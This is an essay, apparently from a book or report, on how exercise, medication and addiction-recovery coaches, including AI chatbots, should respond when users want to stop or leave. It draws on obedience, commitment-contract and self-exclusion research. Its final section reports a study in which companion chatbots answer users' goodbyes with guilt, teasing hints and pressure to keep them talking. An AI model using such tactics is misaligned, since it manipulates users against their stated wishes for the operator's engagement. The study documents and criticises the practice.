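| Partner in the second round | Change in total time from the first round | Advantage over working alone | Effect size |
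|---|---|---|---|
| None | −47.0 seconds | | |
| Apparently live student | +33.1 seconds | 80.1 seconds | 1.58 |
| Cartoon-like partner | −9.8 seconds | 37.2 seconds | 0.74 |
| Animated character | −18.4 seconds | 28.6 seconds | 0.57 |

Students with a software partner still tired, but less than those exercising alone. The advantage averaged about six or seven seconds per plank over five planks. The animated character's effect is the less certain of the two, since it wasn't significant when the researchers analysed the data another way (p = 0.13). In earlier experiments by the same group, participants worked no harder with an encouraging partner than with a silent one.

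Students with a software partner didn't report significantly more exertion, less enjoyment or weaker plans to exercise the next day than those working alone. That is good for a fitness game but less clearly good for a patient, because her sense of effort is one of the few warnings a coach gets. The software partners also seem to have lowered students' confidence, which is a drawback for patients who already doubt themselves. Before the second round, students with a partner expected to manage about 183 seconds in total, compared with 236 for those working alone.

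I would not copy this design for rehabilitation, because it makes stopping feel like letting the team down. It also depended on falsely telling students that the software partner was programmed to tire like a real person, when in fact it always outlasted them. A partner for the knee patient could do the prescribed ten bends alongside her and finish when she does.

### A robot coach that couldn't keep quiet

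Winkle and colleagues' talking robot stood by a treadmill and led ten people through Couch to 5km, an NHS programme of three sessions a week for nine weeks. One person dropped out midway.

At first a fitness instructor used a tablet to choose what the robot said. The software recorded each choice together with the runner's speed, heart rate, personality scores and other details, and it soon began suggesting remarks. A suggestion scored 1 if the instructor accepted it, −1 if he refused it and 0 if he let it through without responding. The software compared each new situation with earlier ones and chose the remark with the highest expected score.

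By the end, the robot had led 28 sessions by itself. The instructor thought two of the runners needed different handling. The robot treated them differently, while a coach that followed fixed rules treated them almost identically. One runner said the robot had become better at telling them to slow down when they were really tired. The instructor had left "speed up" out of the fixed-rule version because saying it at the wrong time could be dangerous.

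The robot learned what to say and to whom, but not when to stay silent. It made a suggestion whenever new data arrived, twice a second, until the researchers limited it to one every 30 seconds. They think this happened partly because they hadn't given the software a proper way to learn that doing nothing was sometimes right. A text coach could develop the same fault if every conversation in its training data ends with the coach sending another message. The robot also couldn't end a session. It could tell a runner to slow down, but "stop" wasn't among the actions the instructor could teach it.

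### People who carried on because a robot told them to

A coach that keeps talking is a bigger problem if people do what it says. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, studied this in a series of experiments modelled on Stanley Milgram's 1960s work, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. Participants in the newer experiments instead did a boring task, renaming computer files by hand from ".jpg" to ".png" in batches that grew from 10 files to as many as 5,000.

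In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the first experiment. Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they liked. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter asked them to continue because "we need more data". If they insisted, the experimenter said that there wasn't enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. The session ended if they still refused, or after 80 minutes. If someone gave in and later tried to quit again, the experimenter started over with the mildest prompt.

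According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a person in the next room controlled the robot that appeared to run the session, using prepared and improvised replies. The researchers later tried other machines in the same role.

| Who urged people to continue | Stayed for the full 80 minutes |
|---|---|
| Man in a lab coat | 86% |
| Small humanoid robot | 46% |
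| Disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| Computer server with lights and sound | 50% |

Many people argued with the humanoid robot or proposed compromises, then went on renaming files. Some said afterwards they had thought the robot might be broken. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and suggest that its apparent authority mattered more. But one round of this research had only 32 people across three kinds of machine, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

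In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance under human and humanoid*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task and found a smaller gap, with 63% obeying a robot and 75% a human. In this version, a pause of more than ten seconds triggered a prompt, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. People supervised by the robot renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 under a human. A patient who obeys a machine may likewise put in little effort.

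*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) comes closer to coaching. Sixty people practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. Each time they asked to move on, a coach urged them to keep practising, and let them stop only on the fifth request. Participants had practised for about nine minutes before first asking. After that, they continued for another 21.5 minutes on average with a human coach, and just under ten with the two robots. Their on-screen scores showed that they had already reached the pass mark, and in later prompts the coach acknowledged that their performance was good enough.

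The more conscientious participants kept going longer with the robots. If that holds for patients, a coach that nags will get the most extra work from people who already push themselves, including some who should be resting.

These results don't show that half of all patients would exercise through pain because an app told them to. The participants were mostly young volunteers doing a dull task in a single session, and they may have wanted to please the researcher. Pain is a much better reason to stop than boredom, and a phone is easier to ignore than a robot on the desk. In the radar study, people practised for 15.6 minutes after their first request when the coach was in the room and 11.7 minutes when it was on a video link, though the difference was borderline.

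Patients may be easier to push in other ways. The knee patient may be frightened and short of sleep, and she depends on the hospital that provides the app. Some participants in the file experiments seem to have been responding to the people in charge of the robot rather than to the robot itself, and she could respond to the hospital in the same way. A language model can also now argue with her at length without a hidden human operator.

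The experiments do show that continuing after being urged is poor evidence of agreement. An operator that records "patient resumed after encouragement" as a success will count some people who gave in. An AI coach that acts like a boss may also be less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes a study in which a humanoid robot persuaded people less when the researchers presented it as an authority than when they presented it as a helpful peer.

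### The right to refuse

An adult who is able to make the decision may refuse treatment, however unwise the refusal looks to others. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires clinicians to assume that an adult has this ability unless there is evidence that she doesn't, and an unwise choice alone isn't such evidence. When clinicians do have doubts, they usually look at four abilities:

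- *Understanding.* The knee patient can say in her own words what the exercises are for and what may happen if she stops.
- *Appreciation.* She accepts that this applies to her. Someone who can explain why knees stiffen after surgery, but insists that she never had an operation, does not.
- *Reasoning.* She can weigh the options against what she cares about. "I can live with a stiff knee, but I can't face this every day" is reasoning, whether or not her physiotherapist agrees.
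- *Expressing a choice.* She can state a decision and keep to it long enough for somebody to act on it.

A patient's capacity to make decisions depends on the decision and the time. She may be able to decide whether to refuse knee bends but not how to manage her finances, and strong painkillers may leave her less able to decide at midnight than at noon.

Ethicists disagree about whether the standard for decision-making capacity should be stricter when a refusal is more dangerous. A stricter standard protects people from fatal mistakes, but it also means that the same patient, with the same understanding, might count as able to accept a treatment but unable to refuse it. The dispute matters little for knee bends, because a patient who refuses them can change her mind tomorrow and lose little.

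A coach shouldn't require her to demonstrate the four abilities before it will stop, and it can't assess capacity reliably from a few typed lines. If she seems confused about where she is or what surgery she had, the coach should get a person involved quickly, since new confusion after an operation can be a sign of infection. It should still stop the exercises. If she lacks capacity, other people may have to decide in her interests, but the app shouldn't decide for her.

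### Accepting the refusal

When the knee patient says she is finished with the exercises, the coach can start with "All right, we'll stop." It then asks about chest pain, breathlessness, fever and calf swelling. If she has none of these, it tells her once that her knee may stay stiff and that stiffness is harder to treat later. It then offers to tell her physiotherapist, who might change the exercises or the pain relief.

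She doesn't have to give a reason. If she gives one, the coach should offer to pass it on in her own words, because a physiotherapist learns much more from "pain was 8 out of 10 every night" than from "non-compliant". The coach should mention the risk again only if something changes, for example if she says her knee bends less than it did last week.

She may not want the physiotherapist to know. If the hospital requires the app to report that she has stopped, the coach should tell her so plainly and not present it as a choice. Otherwise it should respect her answer and leave her the number to ring. But if she may be in immediate danger and can't call for help, the coach should alert someone.

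### Stopping a medicine

Most people can stop an exercise programme on any afternoon without immediate danger, but some medicines are risky to stop suddenly:

- Stopping beta-blockers abruptly can bring on chest pain or even a heart attack, especially in people with heart disease.
- Steroid tablets, taken for more than a few weeks, can suppress the body's own production of a hormone it needs to survive. A sudden stop can be fatal.
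- Epilepsy medicines prevent seizures, and stopping them can cause severe ones. Stopping long-term sedatives such as diazepam can do the same.
- Blood thinners protect only while people take them. The knee patient may have some for the first weeks after surgery, when clots are a particular risk.

Medication apps are mostly designed for people who forget doses, so they do little for someone who has decided to stop because of side effects, cost or doubts about whether the medicine works. Smart pill bottles record only that somebody opened the lid, so their data can't show whether a missed dose was forgotten or skipped on purpose.

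Suppose Martin, the warehouse worker with high blood pressure, takes a beta-blocker and tells his medication app, "I'm not taking these any more." The app should ask when he took the last one and whether he has any chest pain. It can say that the decision is his, but that stopping this medicine suddenly is dangerous. It can also tell him that he should speak to a pharmacist or doctor today about coming off it safely, and it should offer to contact the surgery for him.

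The app should also offer to pass on Martin's reason. Beta-blockers often make people tired, and he gave up his evening walks because he was exhausted after work. His doctor may be able to prescribe something else, which could also help him start walking again. The app shouldn't make up a schedule for reducing the dose, because a safe one depends on the drug, the dose and his heart.

If Martin still says no, he is entitled to stop, and the app should give him the pharmacy's number and the symptoms that need urgent help. The app can reasonably warn him more than it would about knee bends, because the harm could come within days and he may not be able to undo it. It is justified in making sure he has understood the danger, but not in asking him every evening whether he has changed his mind.

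The app also has to turn off the dose reminders, which for some medicines is a matter of safety. Someone who has been off the epilepsy drug lamotrigine for more than a few days normally has to build the dose up again slowly, because going straight back to the full amount raises the risk of a severe skin reaction. A patient who follows an old reminder and takes her usual tablets after a week without them could end up in hospital. Once a patient has stopped, the app should suggest restarting only after a pharmacist or doctor has confirmed the dose.

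## Promises made in advance: addiction recovery and commitment contracts

A coach that stops urging a user when she asks it to has done what she wanted. This is less clear if she told it a few days earlier to ignore such a request. Suppose Ruth, who has not had a drink for seven weeks, writes to her recovery app on Monday, "If I tell you on Friday that I want wine, don't let me talk you round." On Friday evening, she types, "Leave it, I'm having a glass."

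Ruth gave both instructions, so the coach can't choose between them just by respecting her wishes. Relenting would mean dropping a decision she made when she was sober and rested, but holding firm would mean arguing with a competent adult in her own kitchen because of something she wrote four days ago. This is the strongest kind of case for holding firm, since Ruth set the goal herself and asked for the pressure.

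### Why Friday disagrees with Monday

Economists put reversals like Ruth's down to present bias, the extra pull of immediate rewards, and usually write it as the beta-delta model. In this model, the value a person puts today on a course of action is:

*V* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the pleasure or pain she gets today, *u*₁ is what she gets tomorrow, and so on. The factor *δ* gives each further day slightly less weight, but over a week it is close enough to 1 to ignore. The factor *β* reduces the weight of every day after today by the same proportion. Someone with a *β* of 1 has no present bias.

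Suppose that drinking would give Ruth 6 units of relief on Friday and cost her 10 on Saturday, through a hangover, a miserable shift and regret. Let her *β* be 0.55. On Monday, both the relief and the cost lie in the future, so drinking on Friday is worth:

0.55 × (6 − 10) = −2.2

That is below zero, so she plans to resist. On Friday, the relief is immediate and only the cost is discounted:

6 − (0.55 × 10) = 0.5

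Now drinking looks worthwhile, although she has learned nothing new since Monday.

The units are invented, but the 0.55 comes from an experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) estimated it from how often members went, and found that members expected to behave as if their *β* were 0.84. If Ruth makes the same mistake, she predicts on Monday that Friday's drink will be worth 6 − 8.4 = −2.4 and expects to resist it easily.

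This overconfidence also makes it hard for her to choose a penalty. Suppose she agrees to lose 1 unit on Saturday if she drinks, and Friday turns out worse than usual, making the relief worth 8. Drinking is then worth 8 − (0.55 × 11) = 1.95, so she drinks and loses the extra unit, which leaves her worse off than if she had promised nothing. A penalty of about 4.6 would have stopped her, but on Monday she would have thought it unnecessary.

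### Paying to stay off cigarettes

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a commitment contract with smokers in the southern Philippines. A smoker opened a bank account with at least 50 pesos (about $1) and for six months could deposit money but not withdraw it. If a urine test then found no trace of nicotine, the bank returned everything. Otherwise it gave the money to charity.

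Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Two-thirds failed the test. Most of those who failed had stopped depositing early, which limited their losses.

The offer still seems to have helped. A year after the start, the bank gave a surprise test, with no deposit at stake, to everyone it could find. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test.

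It is less clear that the contract itself caused this. In the largest of the three rounds, about 59 of the 515 smokers who received the offer passed the surprise test, while about 44 would have passed at the comparison group's rate. Only nine of the 59 had signed, so signing can explain at most nine of the roughly 15 extra passes. Some of the difference may be chance, or, as Giné and colleagues suggest, hearing about the contract may have encouraged people who turned it down.

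A bank employee also visited most signers every week to collect their deposits. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from these visits. The difference matters for AI coaches, which can check in every week without holding anyone's savings.

In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Halpern, French and colleagues compared deposits with plain rewards. They assigned 2,538 people, made up of employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends, to usual care or to a programme worth about $800 to those who quit. In the reward programmes, the researchers provided all of that money. In the deposit programmes, participants first put up $150 of their own, which they got back along with $650 if they quit.

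| Programme | Accepted it | Did not smoke for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Own deposit plus rewards | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Usual care | | 6.0% |

Rewards helped more people because far more people accepted them. But among the roughly one in seven people who would have accepted either, Halpern and colleagues estimated that the deposit raised the share who quit by 13.2 percentage points over rewards alone, with a plausible range of 3 to 23. Risking their own money seems to work well for the few people willing to do it. A coach could therefore offer a binding promise to users who ask for one, but requiring one from everyone would put most users off.

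### People who signed and lost

A contract that helps on average can still hurt most of the people who sign it. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) visited 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines and offered half of them a savings account with fixed regular deposits and a penalty they set themselves. According to a blog post by Hofmann (John's earlier surname), the bank closed the account and charged the penalty if a saver fell three deposits behind.

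Twenty-seven per cent of the people offered an account opened one. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, while the control group saved 27 pesos on average. But 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid a penalty of about a day's wage.

Most people either stopped straight after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well, because illness or lost work would have interrupted savers at various points. John suggests that the penalties, like Ruth's, were too weak to overcome present bias. People who seemed to understand their own present bias were less likely to sign, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

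Other contracts have similar records. In the studies John reviewed, only 20% of people who bet money on losing weight won their bets, though 63% of those who pledged never to go two weeks without visiting the gym kept their pledge. People who fail may still benefit, for example by smoking less for two months.

Some people also sign without a clear idea of what the contract is worth to them. Carrera and colleagues let gym members choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks, and 49% chose the condition, perhaps to make themselves exercise. The researchers also offered $80 only for going *fewer* than a set number of times. Nobody who wants to exercise more has a reason to accept that, yet between 27% and 34% did, depending on the number. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

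The researchers checked that members hadn't mixed up the two offers. Members seem to have been bad at judging what the contracts were worth, and some may have felt they ought to say yes. When the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that people at the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go, fewer wanted a contract to go more often. The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits, but the researchers estimated that it left those who chose it $18.69 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

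So Ruth may tell the coach "don't let me talk you round" without having thought it through. Before the coach accepts the instruction, it can show her how her last few plans went, describe what it would do on a bad Friday, and ask whether she still wants to give it. If she says no, she avoids making a promise she would have regretted.

### Which Ruth to obey

The beta-delta model describes Ruth's two rankings but can't settle which one the coach should follow. Economists usually favor the plan she made on Monday. One reason is that Ruth agrees with that plan on almost every other day. On Thursday she hopes to stay sober, and on Saturday she will wish that she had. Another reason comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on free will, which holds that people have desires about their own desires. Ruth may want the wine while wishing that she didn't, and a coach that holds firm is then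 supporting the desire she identifies with.

Others think the authority to decide belongs to the person who has to live through the evening. Ruth may know something on Friday that she didn't know on Monday, for example that her mother is dying. The earlier decision isn't always the more sensible one, either. Someone with a hangover may swear off alcohol for life. And a person who has received a promise can normally release whoever made it, which is what Ruth is now doing for the coach.

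The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case in which a person might be unable to release someone from a promise. A young Russian with socialist ideals signs away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him undo it, whatever he says in middle age. If he changes enough, she may feel that the man who could release her no longer exists. But the case depends on the Russian's character changing over years. Ruth has had four days and a hard shift, so she is plainly still the person to whom the coach made its promise.

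The same idea can also count against binding, since a person who has really become somebody else might owe nothing to her former self's instructions. Ethicists raise this objection to advance instructions in psychiatry. But *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared studies involving patients, clinicians and others in three countries, and found that few participants worried about it. They were more concerned that nobody would find the document in a crisis, or that it would be out of date.

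A position between these two is based on the person's state of mind rather than the date. Monday's instruction should prevail if something on Friday damages Ruth's judgement in a way she foresaw. An advance instruction therefore has most force when illness takes away a person's capacity to decide, and least when she has simply changed her mind. A craving usually falls between these cases, because it narrows Ruth's attention but she still knows what the wine is and what Saturday will be like.

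This seems the best of the three positions for a coach. Under the earlier model of when to press a user, Ruth's message on Monday is evidence that her wish on Friday will pass, so it justifies an attempt to change her mind that the coach wouldn't otherwise make. But Ruth can still decide, so the message doesn't justify a long argument.

### Binding instructions in psychiatry

The most serious real examples are self-binding directives. In one, a patient who has had severe episodes of mental illness writes, while well, that clinicians should treat her in a future episode even if she refuses. People also call these Ulysses contracts, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

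For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder through a British charity, and 77% thought such a directive was a good idea. Among the 565 who gave clear reasons, 82% were in favour, and most of those said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. About a third of the 565 had been detained under mental health law, so they knew what compulsory treatment was like.

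Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 said that their thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and 26 raised objections of principle, such as human rights.

Support among patients generally may be lower than these figures suggest. Only 5.6% of the people the charity emailed completed a questionnaire. Respondents first read that some people thought the idea was a good one, and were then asked about respecting a care plan without being told explicitly that this could mean treatment by force. The results also don't apply easily to Ruth, because many respondents described being well and being unwell as two quite different conditions, and an evening of wanting a drink usually involves no such change.

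The Netherlands has a specific law on these directives. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) describes the law's checks on both writing and using a directive. These checks make the process slow. Scholten and colleagues report that getting legal permission can take more than four weeks, and an episode may have done its damage by then. Neither Germany nor England and Wales has such a law. German law makes a patient's advance refusals binding but does not let her set her own conditions for forced treatment.

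### Gambling bans that people set for themselves

Self-exclusion from gambling is much simpler. A British gambler can register with GAMSTOP, a free national scheme, and every licensed gambling site must then check whether she is on GAMSTOP's list when she tries to log in. GAMSTOP's *Privacy Policy* says that she can't cancel early. The scheme doesn't use her consent as its legal basis for running the ban, because she would be entitled to withdraw that consent.

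| | Dutch self-binding directive | British online self-exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can set it up | A patient aged 16 or over, after an independent doctor confirms her capacity | The gambler herself, after an identity check |
| What it allows | Specified treatment despite her refusal | Gambling sites turn her away |
| What activates it | Conditions she has described, a second psychiatrist's review and a judge's permission | Registration |
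| How long it lasts | Periods she states for the document and for the treatment | At least six months, one year or five years |
| How it ends | It expires, or she revokes it under the same conditions that applied to writing it | After the minimum period, she asks to leave and waits at least 24 hours |

The Dutch law requires more checks because it allows people to be treated by force, which can do serious harm. Keeping someone off a betting site does her little harm, even if she was wrong to ask for it.

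The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* code, which sets out good practice for individual gambling companies, makes a ban easier to enter than to leave. A customer should be able to exclude herself at once. When her chosen period ends, the ban stays in place until she asks by phone or in person to gamble again, and then waits a day. The delay gives her time to reconsider, and nobody has to judge whether she is ready. This suits an AI coach well, since software is a poor judge of whether someone has recovered.

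People can get around these bans. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a multi-venue scheme in which about a third of members gambled somewhere they had banned themselves from. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reports that people most often evade Sweden's national ban by using unlicensed foreign casinos. Users still described the ban as a respite. A ban can be useful even if people can evade it, so long as it makes gambling harder when they are tempted.

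A self-exclusion scheme also keeps people away from something harmful without requiring them to take part in anything. A gambler who registers for five years doesn't have to talk to the people who run it or explain herself to them. Ruth could sensibly ask for a similar lock on her account with a wine delivery company, but self-exclusion is no precedent for locking her into conversations with a coach.

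### From A-CHESS to chatbots

Recovery apps have mostly relied on support, with only mild forms of binding. The best-known early example is A-CHESS, a smartphone app for people leaving residential treatment for alcohol dependence. It connected them with others in recovery, had a help button, and could warn them when they came near a place they had listed as risky, such as a favourite bar. The user makes a small promise in advance by listing these places, but she can still walk in.

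David Gustafson and colleagues published a randomised trial of A-CHESS with 349 patients in 2014. Patients with the app reported an average of 1.39 risky drinking days in the previous 30, compared with 2.75 for those who had only usual care. The trial tested the whole app, so it can't show whether the warnings helped.

*A randomized trial testing digital medicine support models*, a later study by Quanbeck, Chih and colleagues, gave 558 people with mild to moderate drinking problems a digital programme to use alone, with peer support, or with support from a clinic. Heavy drinking days fell across the three groups. But every group had the programme, and people tend to join such trials when their drinking is at its worst, so some of the fall might have happened without it.

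Recent evidence on chatbots is moderately encouraging. *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine*, a 2026 review, describes a six-month trial with 99 people in which 19.5% of drug tests were positive among participants who had a chatbot, compared with 29.6% among those who didn't. But 41% of participants dropped out, often because the researchers lost contact with them or they went to prison. If people who relapsed were more likely to drop out, the tests will have missed much of their drug use.

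*AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 people, in which conversational AI raised the chance of having quit smoking at six months by 29%. If 10 in 100 people would have quit without it, about 13 would have quit with it.

Other recent work varies in what it can show about someone like Ruth:

- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)*, tested an on-screen agent for alcohol problems alongside usual treatment. Agents of this type follow scripted paths, so a user can't talk them out of anything in the way that she might a language model.
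- Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, studied whether a recovery chatbot was practical and acceptable to patients, which comes before asking whether it keeps anyone sober.
- Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, put 25 prompts from a fictional drinker to seven public chatbots over seven simulated days. A fictional drinker can't relapse or delete the app.

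To find out how long a coach should hold to Monday's instruction, researchers could run a micro-randomised trial of what it does on Friday.

### Drinking tonight, drinking less and leaving

"I'm having a glass" is only one of the things Ruth might say, and her instruction doesn't cover them all.

If a user who is seven weeks sober wants to drink, the AI coach should do what she asked it to do earlier in the week. It can show her the message she wrote, suggest that she wait 20 minutes, and offer to call the friend she named. If she still wants to drink after that, the coach can ask whether she has to drive or look after anyone, then say no more about it. Afterwards, it should ask how she is without announcing that her streak has gone back to zero, since a broken streak can itself discourage people.

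If Ruth instead says that she wants to drink moderately rather than abstain, she is changing her goal, which an instruction about Friday cravings doesn't forbid. But the timing matters. It may well be a settled decision if she says it on a Tuesday morning, but at nine on Friday night she may just be finding a more acceptable way to ask for a drink. The coach can then say, "Let's look at that tomorrow," and needn't debate it that night.

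When they do discuss moderation, the coach should tell Ruth once that it works for some people but is unlikely to work for someone who has been severely dependent on alcohol, and that it can be dangerous with liver disease or certain medicines. Ruth should have the chance to talk to her doctor, and she may still choose moderation.

If Ruth wants to leave the programme, Monday's message is irrelevant. She asked for help resisting wine and never agreed to stay with the app. The coach should let her go, even if it suspects she is leaving so that she can drink.

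### Keeping in touch when the goal changes

Many recovery programmes have made abstinence a condition of help, so a patient who drank lost her place. Harm reduction instead tries to reduce the damage that drinking or drug use does, whether or not the person stops. Needle exchanges are one example.

The argument for keeping contact is that danger often rises when someone returns to use. A person who has been off heroin for two months has lost much of her tolerance, so the dose she used to take may now kill her. A coach that has closed her account for breaking the rules can't tell her that, or remind her to carry naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Someone who has gone back to drinking heavily every day can have seizures if she stops suddenly, so she needs medical advice first, and a coach that urges her to quit tonight could hurt her.

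Critics reply that a coach which readily accepts a smaller goal may help people talk themselves into a relapse. Someone who can't stop after one drink will find a firm rule of no drinks easier to keep than a limit of two. This is a good reason for the coach not to propose moderation to a user committed to abstinence, but a weak one for dropping a user who has already changed her goal, because she will drink either way and dropping her ends her contact with the programme. The coach can stop working towards abstinence, help her keep to the limit she has set, and ask on an agreed date how it is going.

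### The terms of a fair instruction

An instruction that Ruth could fairly give her coach might read like this:

> For the next 30 days, if I say after 6 p.m. that I want to drink, show me this message once and ask me to wait 20 minutes. Then offer to ring Jo. If I still want to drink, stop arguing. If I ask you to change this instruction, change it the next day. If I ask to leave, let me leave straight away.

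The instruction is narrow enough for Ruth to picture what she is agreeing to. "Never let me give up" would cover tonight's wine, a change of goal and cancelling the app, though she was probably thinking only of the wine. The instruction also limits how long the coach can press her, which matters because people are bad at predicting how they will feel later. The operator should record it as Ruth's own instruction, so that it doesn't outrank what she says later.

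Thirty days is short compared with the five-year ban a gambler can choose, but a shorter term makes sense because the coach will be speaking to Ruth throughout, while a gambling ban only blocks websites. When the instruction expires, the coach should ask whether she wants another and treat no reply as a no. GAMSTOP offers automatic renewal to people who pick a five-year ban, which is reasonable because the ban requires nothing of them, but a coaching company has too much to gain from renewals that users forget about.

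Companies' commercial interests are a general reason for caution. Gambling businesses lose money when customers ban themselves, and *Context matters* reports that staff tried to talk some gamblers out of it. A coaching company, by contrast, benefits from a user's promise never to leave, so it will readily accept one. Because of this conflict of interest, it should never keep the money if a user stakes a deposit and fails.

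The waiting period applies only to loosening the instruction. If Ruth asks the coach on Friday night to drop it, the coach can show her the message once, as agreed, and make the change on Saturday. She should be able to make the instruction stricter more quickly, though a stricter rule she writes while hungover is worth reviewing the next day too.

The exit has no waiting period, and it should work from a settings page as well as in the conversation. The promise can still be worth making even though she could leave on Friday at nine. She can already silence her phone, and most people who want a glass of wine don't want to abandon their recovery. They are more likely to leave if that is the only way to end an argument with the coach. Any lock on her wine delivery account can stay in place for the period she chose, as long as a separate service runs it and she knew about this when she signed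 up.

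## What the system does once the user is leaving

Ruth's recovery app has to let her leave when she asks, but its operator still decides what it shows her as she leaves. An obvious choice is "Are you sure?" That question can catch an accidental tap, or a wish to quit that would have passed by morning. The operator may also include it because some people who see it will give up on cancelling and pay for another month.

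The question is worded the same whatever the operator's motive, so Ruth has to judge by what comes with it. An operator that cares about her sobriety asks once, tells her something she can use, and acts on her answer, while one that cares about her subscription asks again on the next screen. How a company treats people who aren't leaving is a clearer test. A man who pays for a running app every month and hasn't run since spring has failed at his goal, but he is an ideal customer because he costs almost nothing to serve. If the company questions everyone who cancels but never reminds him that he is still paying, it is probably protecting its income.

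### What keeping a subscriber is worth

Suppose the running app costs $15 a month and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month. If that rate stays constant, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and pays $300. If the company then adds a few screens to the cancellation process and the rate falls to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $375. The company earns 25% more per subscriber without helping anyone run more.

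Companies that fund their apps with advertising have a similar reason to prolong each session. If a team tests two farewell messages and keeps the one that produces longer sessions, it may select a manipulative message without intending or even discussing manipulation.

Alberts suggests paid subscriptions with a "graduation" phase, in which close support gives way to resources people consult as needed. The proposal is untested, and a subscription company still loses money when somebody graduates. A fixed price for a twelve-week programme would remove more of this conflict, since the company would earn the same whether the user left in week 12 or stayed longer.

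### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The best evidence on what software says to departing users comes from AI companions, which are chatbots that offer friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed half among some of the longest ones. The app can detect from a farewell that a user is about to leave, while there is still time to reply.

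The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated the users. It chatted for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified each reply. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; the average across all 1,200 replies is 31%.

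Three experiments, with more than 3,300 American adults in total, tested the effects of such replies. In the main one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to an AI companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye when prompted, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and an invented app's reply, then rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with those of the audit.

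| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Claims to hold the user back physically | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
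| Says the companion needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics.)

All five tactics kept people talking. The strongest was a hint, in which Jessie said there was one more thing before the user left. The study's claim of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this tactic and refers to messages sent. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation.

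Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, a pattern that fits short, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. These explanations rely on feelings that people reported afterwards, so they are less certain than the increase itself.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. More than 40% of people were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot just after it sent a message meant to make them feel guilty. An operator that counts messages would record all this as engagement, although many of those people were trying to leave.

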